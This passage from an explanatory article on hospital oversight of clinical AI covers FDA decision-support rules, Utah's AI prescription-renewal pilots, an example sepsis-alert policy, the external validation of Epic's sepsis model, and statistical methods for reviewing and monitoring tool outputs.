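| Sepsis score calls a nurse to the bedside | Missed or late treatment | One step away | A false alarm costs minutes, but a missed case may be fatal | Moderate | High |
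| The same score places an order for fluid | Fluid in the lungs | Immediate | Difficult | High | High, and probably refused |

The last two rows describe the same model with the same accuracy, so a tier applies to a specific use of a tool. A hospital that rates whole products will miss it when someone connects an approved score to a new order.

Averaging the ratings also seems unwise. A use that could kill someone within the hour shouldn't drop to medium just because it scores well on everything else. WakeMed in North Carolina has a simpler limit. Its chief medical information officer, Neal Chawla, told Becker's that a human has so far always been between its AI and the patient. That rule is clear, but how well it works depends on how much attention that person can give.

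### Who decides

The simplest arrangement is a single central committee that decides every request. It can apply one standard to everybody, and it is more likely to notice that two departments want to buy the same thing, or that three alerts will interrupt the same nurse. A small hospital may have no realistic alternative, because the few people who understand these tools are already on the committee. The usual complaint is delay. Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, warned in an interview with Becker's Hospital Review that a single committee can become a "choke point".

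Bryan Health's five workgroups divide the same job by expertise, and a full review of a proposal involves sixty questions. Joyce and colleagues report that Bryan Health designed the initial triage to keep this process from delaying deployment. The argument for separate workgroups is that a security specialist and a nurse look for different faults, and a mixed committee with a long agenda may hear from only one of them. Atlantic Health System, in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, divides the work more simply. Lubell (2025), in *As they push ahead with AI, health leaders must set rules*, describes a privacy and legal check there and a separate review of clinical impact by health professionals, analysts, statisticians and ethicists.

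But the groups can miss dangers that depend on more than one group's answers. The data team may confirm that laboratory results reach the software within an hour, and the clinical team may confirm that the alert is useful, without either team asking whether the alert is still useful when the results are an hour old. Whoever combines the five groups' answers has to look for such problems, because they won't show up in any one group's answers.

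Emory leaves more of the decision to its specialties and departments, which can set up their own AI governance. They pass a proposal upwards if it raises issues such as autonomy in dealing with patients, "agentic" behaviour (software that carries out a series of actions by itself), conflicts of interest or unauthorised use of AI. Safdar argues that specialists "know what they need" and deserve trust if they also know when to ask for help. A radiology department that has compared image-reading products for years probably judges them better than a general committee could.

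This works less well for a tool that crosses departments. A sepsis alert affects emergency doctors, ward nurses, kidney specialists and cardiologists, and the department that wants it may not be the one whose patients it endangers. Safdar's triggers might not cover it either, since an alert to a nurse doesn't deal with patients directly and may not count as agentic. A hospital that copies Emory should probably add two triggers, one for outputs that can start a treatment and one for outputs that affect patients under another specialty's care.

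None of these accounts reports whether patients did better under one arrangement than another. The choice depends mainly on the hospital's size and on how many of its tools are used in more than one department. Large systems can reasonably let specialties draft their own statements while a central group keeps the inventory and decides high-risk cases.

### What federal clearance does and doesn't settle

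The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, hasn't reviewed many of the AI tools hospitals use, though committees sometimes hope it has already decided what a tool may be used for. Joyce and colleagues note that much administrative and documentation software falls outside the FDA's authority, and some falls outside any federal regulation.

Software that helps clinicians make decisions may or may not count as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in 2016, exempts some of it, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued only three weeks before. It is non-binding guidance, but the four conditions it interprets are in the statute, and software must meet all of them to escape regulation as a device:

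1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from something like a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

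Under the third condition, the software may inform a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that the FDA has relaxed its reading of this condition since 2022 to give software more room to make single recommendations. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements.

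The fourth condition bears most directly on clinicians' review. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output show what is known and unknown about the particular patient, including missing data. In one of the agency's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The doctor can't tell what information it used from the patient's record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables drove the recommendation. The software fails the condition and counts as a device because she has no basis for disagreeing with its recommendation.

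The FDA considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. It also notes that automation bias increases under time pressure. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a medical device. Drug-interaction and allergy warnings generally aren't devices if they meet all four conditions.

The guidance also lists software that reads a hospitalised patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluid as an example of a non-device. So a tool that suggests fluids may get less federal scrutiny than an alarm that only calls a nurse. This fits the FDA's test, since a doctor choosing fluids on a morning round has time to think. But a tool's non-device status is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong choice could do.

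Clearance covers a device and its intended use, but the hospital still has to choose the threshold, the staff who respond and the protocol they follow. Its patients may also differ from those in the developer's studies, which is one reason to test the device locally before launch. The fourth condition requires only that a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation. Only the hospital can find out whether the nurses on a particular ward have time to do so.

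### General-purpose language models

A statement of permitted use is harder to write for a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because users decide what it is for each time they type a request. Joyce and colleagues make the deployment team responsible for defining the range of uses and testing safety and performance across that range. A team cannot test every request a doctor might type, but it can limit the tasks, the data staff may enter, and where they may put the model's text.

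For generative tools, Ko recommends clear task boundaries, outputs that a reader can trace to their sources, human verification, and limits on writing to the record or acting autonomously. One practical way to apply this is to ask whether the user can check the answer against something she already has in front of her. In an illustrative policy, staff may

- turn a discharge leaflet into plainer language, if a nurse compares the result with the original;
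- summarise a published guideline, with the guideline open beside the summary;
- summarise a patient's record inside the hospital's secure system, if the summary links each statement to its source and a clinician checks those she relies on.

They may not

- ask the model to choose a dose, rule out a diagnosis or decide who should be seen first;
- let its text enter the record before a clinician has read it;
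- put a patient's details into a personal account.

The hospital hasn't tested the model for dosing, and a doctor who has to look up the dose to check the model's answer saves no time. Banning dosing questions will still annoy some doctors, who may well get good answers. If many of them want to ask about dosing, the hospital has a reason to test the model for it and write a separate statement of permitted use.

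Staff will also use tools that nobody has approved. Safdar observed that many people in healthcare already use AI models at home and want the same efficiency at work. Emory responded by providing secure environments that comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, where staff can use leading models appropriately. This seems more promising than a ban alone, which leaves the demand in place and gives staff a reason to hide their use of these tools.

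The instructions also have to be specific. Josephson reports that Judy Molenaar, chief information security officer at Surescripts, whose network carries US prescription records, favours telling employees which models they can use, for which purposes and in which environments. A general instruction such as "Use AI responsibly" doesn't help a resident decide whether to paste a discharge summary into an AI tool. The instructions also need to cover software that staff make themselves, because AI can make this quick. An Oracle product manager told a conference Josephson attended that it could help someone build an application in a day.

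When a committee discovers unapproved use, it should find out what the person was trying to do. Someone who pasted a patient's history into a personal account has created a privacy problem the hospital must deal with. But if six nurses on one ward were using the same chatbot to translate instructions for patients, the ward probably lacks interpreters. Joyce and colleagues advise retraining users where necessary and removing access for serious misuse.

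### Utah's test of removing the clinician

Most hospital policies have a clinician review AI output before it reaches the patient. Utah is testing AI without that review, on a task that seems about as narrow as any in medicine. The pilot runs outside hospitals, but the debate about it is largely over what the AI should be allowed to do.

In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. A patient answers questions online, and the software checks the prescription history, then either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The service covers about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances and injections. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah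 waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene.

The plan for AI prescription renewals in Utah phases out review by doctors. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported at launch that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

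Doctors objected that renewing a prescription can require clinical judgment. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who comes in for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash. The clinician then has to work out whether the drug caused it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only afterwards, called in April for the pilot's immediate suspension. In its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the state pointed out that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That addresses the concern about the first phase, but the pilot is meant to move beyond that phase.

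The state's better argument, made in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), rests on a comparison between the AI and what it would replace. In ordinary practice, a covering doctor may work through a queue of refill requests with little review of each patient's recent results. Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so some patients may otherwise go without their medicine. The memorandum cites an estimate that not taking medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year, though faster renewals could prevent only some of those.

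The same document acknowledges the weakness of the comparison. Doctronic relies on a record of which drugs the patient has collected, which doesn't reliably show recent kidney tests, blood pressure, a new pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. Emergency doctors often lack the full record too, but they can examine the patient. The pilot also covers long-term conditions, where changes over time matter most.

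The office nevertheless decided not to require access to the full record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they declined. It argued that the drug list already left out the medicines for which the record would matter most. But the memorandum also proposes new restrictions on drugs still on the list, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. The office wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it wanted questions about bleeding before each refill and current laboratory results on file. Clinicians had helped draw up the original list, which was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but a second group of clinicians still found gaps in it.

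Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the latest published results, which cover the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed cases where the first asked for more information, and at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians thought the AI was right to decline 69% of the cases it didn't renew and overly cautious in the other 31%.

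Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals, and neither physician was satisfied with about two of them. It held back 28, about nine of them unnecessarily. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would reduce the number held back unnecessarily, but it could also increase the number of renewals that satisfy neither physician.

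These figures are encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The sample was small, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and a renewal counted as appropriate in the 97% figure if either doctor approved it. More importantly, the doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a rash, the doctor reading its summary wouldn't know about it either, and the two would agree. To find such cases, someone would have to interview the patients again or follow what happened to them.

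The state has begun an independent review. In an earlier update, about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, so there are no results yet from renewals issued without a doctor checking them first.

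Utah has since kept the programme but dropped two drugs from it, and has approved other companies' pilots. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a pilot by Nolla Health, whose software prescribes eight creams and gels for acne. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another refill service, August AI, which may serve only stable adults and must screen for drug interactions and suicidality.

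Acne creams are a much easier case than blood thinners. The likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using the cream. The case for removing the doctor from individual decisions is reasonable when errors are mild and reversible and the patient can report the relevant facts, but much weaker when safety depends on a recent kidney test that the software can't access.

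### A full statement for a sepsis alert

The following example statement is for an imaginary hospital, and its numbers are invented. A real hospital's emergency, kidney and heart specialists would have to decide the clinical details.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether a nurse should assess this patient for sepsis now. The score does not inform decisions about fluids, antibiotics or transfer. The absence of an alert is not evidence that a patient is well. |
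| Users | Trained nurses and doctors in the emergency department and on adult wards. |
| Included patients | Adults in those areas, **including patients with kidney failure or heart failure**. |
| Excluded patients | Children; patients who are pregnant or gave birth in the past six weeks; patients receiving comfort care only. |
| Required inputs | Temperature, pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate from the past four hours, and a white cell count from the past 24. If any is missing, the screen shows "no score". |
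| What an alert may set off | A message to the patient's nurse, who assesses the patient at the bedside within 15 minutes. If she suspects sepsis or is unsure, she calls a doctor, who attends within 30 minutes. **The alert does not authorise fluids**, and the software may not place or prepare an order for them. |
| Kidney failure | The message displays any record of dialysis or severe kidney disease. The nurse also asks the patient and looks for a dialysis catheter or fistula, since the record may be incomplete. Before any rapid infusion, a doctor examines the patient, specifies the volume and says when to reassess. Antibiotics do not wait for this decision, but the prescriber checks the dose. |
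| Heart failure | The message displays the diagnosis. Before any rapid infusion, a doctor checks for fluid in the lungs and considers smaller volumes with a reassessment after each, or a drug to raise blood pressure. The diagnosis alone is not a reason to withhold fluids. |
| Required review | The nurse examines the patient after every alert and records "sepsis suspected", "other cause" or "no concern", with a few words of explanation. |
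| Known failures | The score may miss patients who have no fever, have weak immune systems or take drugs that slow the pulse. It gives false alarms after surgery. It is late when staff enter readings late. |
| Fallback | When the tool is off, nurses use the hospital's paper sepsis checklist with every set of vital signs. The charge nurse tells each shift. |
| Suspension | The clinical owner suspends the alert if it triggers treatment without an assessment, if the data feed fails for two hours, or if the vendor changes the model without review. The committee reconsiders it if fewer than one alert in ten leads to suspected sepsis over a month. |

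The statement keeps patients with kidney and heart failure in the alert but changes what happens after it fires. With the statement in place, the charge nurse in Hart's case could not have cited the alert as authority for the infusion. The statement also guards against the opposite mistake of a nurse seeing "heart failure" on the screen and withholding fluid from someone who badly needs it.

The drawback is that ordinary septic patients now have to wait for a doctor before getting fluids. If everyone keeps to the limits, they wait at most 45 minutes from the alert. On a night shift with one doctor covering six wards, the wait could be much longer, and the rule would then harm a different group of patients. Such a hospital might instead let nurses start fluids under a separate protocol once they have examined the patient and ruled out both conditions. Which version is safer depends on how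 quickly doctors actually arrive at night, so the committee should ask the night nurses before it signs.

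## Checking samples of outputs before launch and afterwards

Under the example statement, the committee must reconsider the sepsis alert if fewer than one alert in ten leads to suspected sepsis. To judge whether that limit is strict or lenient, the committee needs to know how often the tool is right about this hospital's patients. Someone therefore has to compare a good number of its outputs with what happened to those patients.

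Federal clearance seldom supplies this evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Published research has a similar gap. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a systematic review of 50 studies, found that 38 used past patients' records and only 12 tested a tool in live use. A vendor's figures may therefore describe how the tool would have performed some years ago at another hospital.

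### Silent testing

Hospitals usually get local figures through silent testing, which hides the outputs from the treating staff so that patients aren't exposed to an untested tool. The software scores every eligible patient and stores each score with the time and the data used to calculate it. Some weeks later, analysts compare the scores with the patients' diagnoses, and clinicians who weren't treating those patients read a sample of the charts.

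Unlike a test on old records, this shows how well the tool copes when readings reach the software late.

Silent testing also keeps the tool from influencing the data used to judge it, because nobody sees its alerts. Suppose a doctor sees a false alert from a live tool and orders cultures and antibiotics to be safe. If the hospital identifies sepsis partly by looking for those orders, the false alarm counts as a correct one.

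The drawback of hiding scores is that a score may correctly identify a patient who is getting worse, and the clinicians treating that patient won't see it. This is usually acceptable because ordinary care continues and nobody yet knows whether the score works. But the committee should decide beforehand whether anyone will look at outputs as they arrive, and a reviewer who sees an obvious emergency must be able to phone the ward.

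The length of the test should depend on how many patients with the condition it includes. Suppose a test covers 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. If the tool flags 40 of those 50, its sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition whom it flags) is 80%, but the small number of cases means the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Narrowing the interval to about four points either way would take 400 patients with sepsis, or 8,000 patients in all. A small hospital might need a year to see that many, so it may have to pool results with similar hospitals or accept a less precise estimate.

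No silent test can show what nurses will do when the alert starts interrupting them, which is why a small pilot should follow it.

### How many alerts are right

A nurse who gets an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value, the share of positive outputs that are correct, answers this. It depends on the tool's sensitivity and on its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom the tool correctly leaves alone. It also depends on how common the condition is, which no vendor can fix in advance:

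positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In this illustration, a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity runs on two groups of 1,000 patients.

| | 5% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 20 |
| True alerts | 40 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 4 |
| Patients without sepsis | 950 | 980 |
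| False alerts | 95 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 40 of 135, about 30% | 16 of 114, about 14% |

The model is equally accurate in both groups, but nurses find sepsis after nearly one in three alerts in the first group and only one in seven in the second. They check almost as many alerts in the second group (114, compared with 135 in the first) but find fewer than half as many cases.

Whether 14% is good enough is a clinical question that depends on what the alert triggers. Doing seven short bedside checks to find one septic patient may be worthwhile, but giving seven patients rapid infusions of fluid to treat the one with sepsis would be dangerous.

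### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known example of independent testing that came after a tool was already in wide use is that of a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals went on to use it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system, who had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of those hospitalisations.

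The main measure was the area under the curve, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model scored 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the threshold Michigan used, the model raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. It flagged about 6,900 hospitalisations, of which about 840 involved sepsis (a positive predictive value of 12%), and missed about 1,700 others that did.

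Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that should come before real use. It also said that Michigan's threshold was low, which would suit a rapid response team that wanted to catch more possible cases, and that a higher one would produce fewer false positives. Epic was right about the threshold, but a higher one would also have missed even more septic patients and would not have changed the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The argument about tuning was stronger, since tuning might have improved the model itself.

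The dispute was partly about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. An early warning has to be judged against the time the sepsis began, and billing codes are a poor guide to that time because hospitals generally assign them after the patient has gone home.

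Results from other hospitals suggest that Michigan's poor result wasn't just bad luck. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an area under the curve of 0.65. However, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites a wide range of figures, from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that this may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from very sick patients' other problems.

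Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different kind of model that a hospital can train on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. For comparison, they set the threshold at each health system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

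| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, which ran silently beside it and had areas under the curve from 0.65 to 0.84. But a hospital that copied another's settings could still get very poor results. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of cases with a threshold of 14, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

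MetroHealth had the lowest prevalence of sepsis but a higher positive predictive value than Michigan, because the tool falsely flagged only 4% of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis, compared with 17% of Michigan's. Prevalence strongly affects positive predictive value when all else is equal, but hospitals usually differ in other ways too.

The table also leaves out patients who became septic within the first hour without a blood count, because the researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from that hour unless a blood count was available. At Michigan these were 30% of all encounters with sepsis. If we count them as missed, the tool caught about 42% of Michigan's cases rather than 60%. An alert might not have added much for someone who was already septic on arrival, but a ward that relied on the tool would need another way to screen these patients.

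The number of alerts is still a problem. Wong and colleagues estimated that a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after the first reduced the total substantially but didn't make the remaining alerts much more reliable.

The new version's alerts were also live during the study, so they may have distorted the results by prompting some of the orders the researchers used to identify sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. The study wasn't designed to show whether fewer patients died.

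By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Reading the charts

All of these figures depend on computer-applied criteria for who had sepsis. The 2026 study counted patients as having sepsis if they had signs of organ failure and a suspected infection, which the researchers inferred from a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. They acknowledge that this leaves out anyone whose sepsis nobody treated. If the tool flagged such a woman, the analysis would count a false alarm, although a sepsis tool is meant to find patients like her.

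A clinician who reads her chart can correct that. In a structured chart review, clinicians answer the same written questions about each selected case, such as whether the patient had sepsis, when staff could first have recognised it, and whether the output would have helped or misled them. Using the same questions makes it harder for reviewers to judge identical errors differently.

A random sample of cases is the fairest way to estimate how often the tool is wrong overall, but it contains very few patients from small groups. If 2% of a hospital's patients are on dialysis, a sample of 300 will include about six of them. Even if the tool is right about all six, its true error rate in dialysis patients could be as high as 39%. With 60 such patients and no errors, the upper limit falls to about 5%. So the review needs extra cases from the groups the committee is worried about.

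Reviewers then have to weight the extra cases back down. Suppose they find 5 errors among 60 dialysis patients and 2 among 240 others. The raw error rate is 7 in 300, or 2.3%. But dialysis patients are 2% of the hospital's patients, so the hospital-wide rate is about 1%. Reporting only the hospital-wide rate would also be misleading, because the tool is wrong about one in twelve dialysis patients.

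Reviewers also need to check patients for whom the tool gave no alert, because a hospital that reads only the charts behind its alerts can count false alarms but can't find missed cases. Most of the drug-alert research has a similar gap, since it can't detect bad alerts that doctors followed. Good charts to start with are those of patients who died, went to intensive care unexpectedly or came back within a few days.

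Two clinicians should judge each case without seeing each other's answers. Before seeing a sepsis risk score, they should also decide whether the patient had sepsis, because the score may sway them. They have to read a drafted note to judge it, but they can first read the transcript or the record and list what a good note must contain. Otherwise they'll probably spot false statements more easily than omissions, such as a missing allergy, because nothing in the note shows that something has been left out.

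The percentage of cases on which two reviewers agree can be flattering. In an example with invented numbers, each reviewer flags 10 of 200 notes as containing a serious error, and they flag the same 4. They agree on those 4 and on the 184 notes that neither flagged, which is 94% agreement. But between them they flagged 16 notes, and they agreed about only a quarter of those. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

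kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two people who each flag 5% of notes at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 94% gives a kappa of (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. That is poor agreement for a judgement the hospital will use to decide on a launch.

When reviewers disagree, they should recheck the chart together. If they still disagree, a third clinician should decide. The hospital should keep each reviewer's original answers, because a pattern in the disagreements may reveal a problem with the form. For example, if one reviewer counts every omitted drug as serious and the other counts only dangerous omissions, the definition of "serious" needs rewriting before reviewers read another 200 notes.

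**Grading the harm.** If reviewers only count errors, a misspelt street name matters as much as a wrong dose of insulin. A better form has them record what could plausibly happen if nobody noticed the error. The grades below are an example for AI-drafted discharge summaries.

| Grade | Example | Plausible result if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Wrong ward name | None |
| Minor | Omits a normal chest X-ray | A repeated test |
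| Moderate | Gives the wrong month for a follow-up scan | Delayed diagnosis |
| Severe | Says the patient stopped a blood thinner she still needs | Stroke |

The phrase "if nobody noticed" keeps the reviewer's grade separate from the discharging doctor's check, which may work less well than the reviewer assumes. If a reviewer marks the blood-thinner error as minor because the doctor would surely catch it, and the hospital then also cites the doctor's signature as a reason to tolerate errors, the hospital has counted the same protection twice.

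### What a clean sample proves

If clinicians review 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no serious errors, the tool's true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 in every 10,000 outputs. This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all 300 outputs are free of serious errors is (1 − *p*)^300, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1%. When a sample contains no serious errors, dividing 3 by the number of outputs reviewed gives approximately the same bound.

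If a note-drafting tool makes one dangerous error in 10,000 notes, as in the earlier example, a sample of 300 would miss it 97% of the time. To bring the upper bound on the error rate down to one in 10,000, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 notes without finding a dangerous error. Reading each note once, at ten minutes per note, would take 5,000 hours.

The bound also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only 80%, the upper bound after 300 apparently clean outputs is about 1.25%.

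Samples are much better at finding common faults. An error that affects one draft in twenty would appear about 15 times in a sample of 300, and the chance of missing it entirely is almost zero. So a clean sample is a good reason to begin a pilot, but the hospital still depends on clinicians to catch rare and dangerous errors by checking individual outputs and reporting problems.

### Setting the limits first

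Before anyone sees the results, the committee should write down which results would make it reject the tool, just as it should for the conditions for suspending one. Otherwise it's easy to find a reason why two severe errors in 300 notes weren't typical.

For the discharge summaries, an illustrative rule might be:

- The pilot begins if 300 summaries contain no severe errors and no more than six moderate ones.
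- If there is one severe error or there are more than six moderate ones, the team looks for the cause, corrects it and reviews 300 new summaries.
- The hospital rejects the tool if there are two or more severe errors.

The new summaries matter because a correction may fix only the cases that revealed the problem. One severe error in 300 would raise the upper bound on the severe error rate from 1% to about 1.6%, so treating it as a narrow miss would be wrong.

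A sepsis alert needs limits on several measures at once, such as sensitivity, positive predictive value and the number of alerts per nurse per shift. It also needs limits for particular groups, because good results in everyone else could hide poor results in dialysis patients. Clinicians should choose these numbers with the planned response to an alert in mind. Analysts can then work out how many patients the test needs to distinguish a pass from a fail.

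### After launch

A tool that passed in March may perform worse in October. Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time as patients, practice, data or the software change. For example, a new laboratory machine may report slightly different values, a cancer unit may open, or doctors may start ordering a test earlier. A hospital can miss the effects of these changes if it looks only at the tool's average performance.

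Combined results can hide a decline at one hospital. Suppose a tool catches 80% of sepsis cases at a large hospital with 900 cases a year and at a small one with 100. If its sensitivity at the small hospital then falls to 50%, the combined figure falls only from 80% to 77%, which looks like ordinary variation, even though half of the small hospital's septic patients get no alert. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* makes the same point about declines confined to a single hospital, patient group or generation of equipment. Separate checks for each site and for the main patient groups are therefore worthwhile. In the 2026 study of Epic's model, an audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no major differences beyond those associated with each group's rate of sepsis, but it covered only one period at four health systems.

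A change in positive predictive value is harder to interpret, because a change in the patients can cause it. If sepsis becomes less common on a ward, the value can drop from 30% to 14%, as in the calculation above, even though the model hasn't changed. Chance can also lower the value. If 30% of alerts are correct in the long run and a ward gets 20 a month, two or fewer will be correct in about one month in 28. A single bad month should lead someone to read the charts, but it doesn't prove that the tool has deteriorated.

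Once a tool is in use, it also affects the figures used to judge it. An early alert may lead to antibiotics that stop an infection before it damages any organs. The patient then never meets the definition of sepsis, and the alert looks false. Other alerts may look correct only because they prompted the orders that count as evidence of sepsis. Dashboards can't show which alerts were affected in these ways, so the hospital needs clinicians to read some charts for as long as the tool is in use.

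Software updates need their own check, even when no scheduled review is due. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* calls for renewed validation after any material update, and the gastroenterology review adds that the hospital should be able to return to the earlier version. A practical method is to keep a set of cases that clinicians have already judged and run the new version on them before it goes live, which quickly shows what has got worse. The team should add fresh cases each time, or it may end up approving versions that do well only on the old set. With a language model, the team should also run each case several times, because the quality of the output can vary between runs.

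Checking samples of outputs doesn't work if the hospital doesn't know that the software has changed. Joyce and colleagues warn that frequent updates may alter a tool's risks, so a contract should require the vendor to tell the hospital about updates.

Hospitals have little research to help them decide how often to check outputs or what limits to set. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources, of which a third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it gave little detail on which measures or statistics to use. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found 18 empirical studies of how clinical AI performs or is overseen after development. Few followed tools in live use, and the evidence from live use came mostly from radiology and from wealthy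 countries. The same group's *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), which covers 25 reviews, found wide agreement that hospitals should monitor their tools but few shared standards for when a result should trigger action or what the action should be.

### Who has time to do it

Many hospitals don't do even the basic checks. Hussein and colleagues reported that two-thirds of US hospitals assess their predictive models for accuracy and half for bias, so at least half don't do both. According to the 2026 study of Epic's model, which cites a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper by Nong and colleagues on how US hospitals use and evaluate such models, health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without internal validation. Hospitals that answer "yes" in a survey may have done anything from a long silent test to a few hours of spreadsheet analysis.

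*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a readiness checklist that staff at George Eliot Hospital, a National Health Service hospital in England, built from their experience with AI tools. They then scored two projects, software that detects fractures on X-rays and an AI-supported pathway for prostate scans, on how ready each had been at the start.

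| Area of the checklist | Fracture software | Prostate pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Information governance and ethics | 100% | 100% |
| Local validation and performance | 67% | 50% |
| Staff readiness | 60% | 40% |
| Monitoring, evaluation and stop rules | 40% | 20% |

The hospital had finished its data-protection work before either project began, but it had done much less to decide how it would notice a failing tool or when it would switch one off. It developed its monitoring arrangements in response to problems. Adesuyi and colleagues are cautious about the scores because people who knew the projects did the rating, nobody checked it independently, and the checklist was applied to the same projects it came from. The scores are one hospital's assessment of itself, though a hospital has little reason to invent a score as low as 20%.

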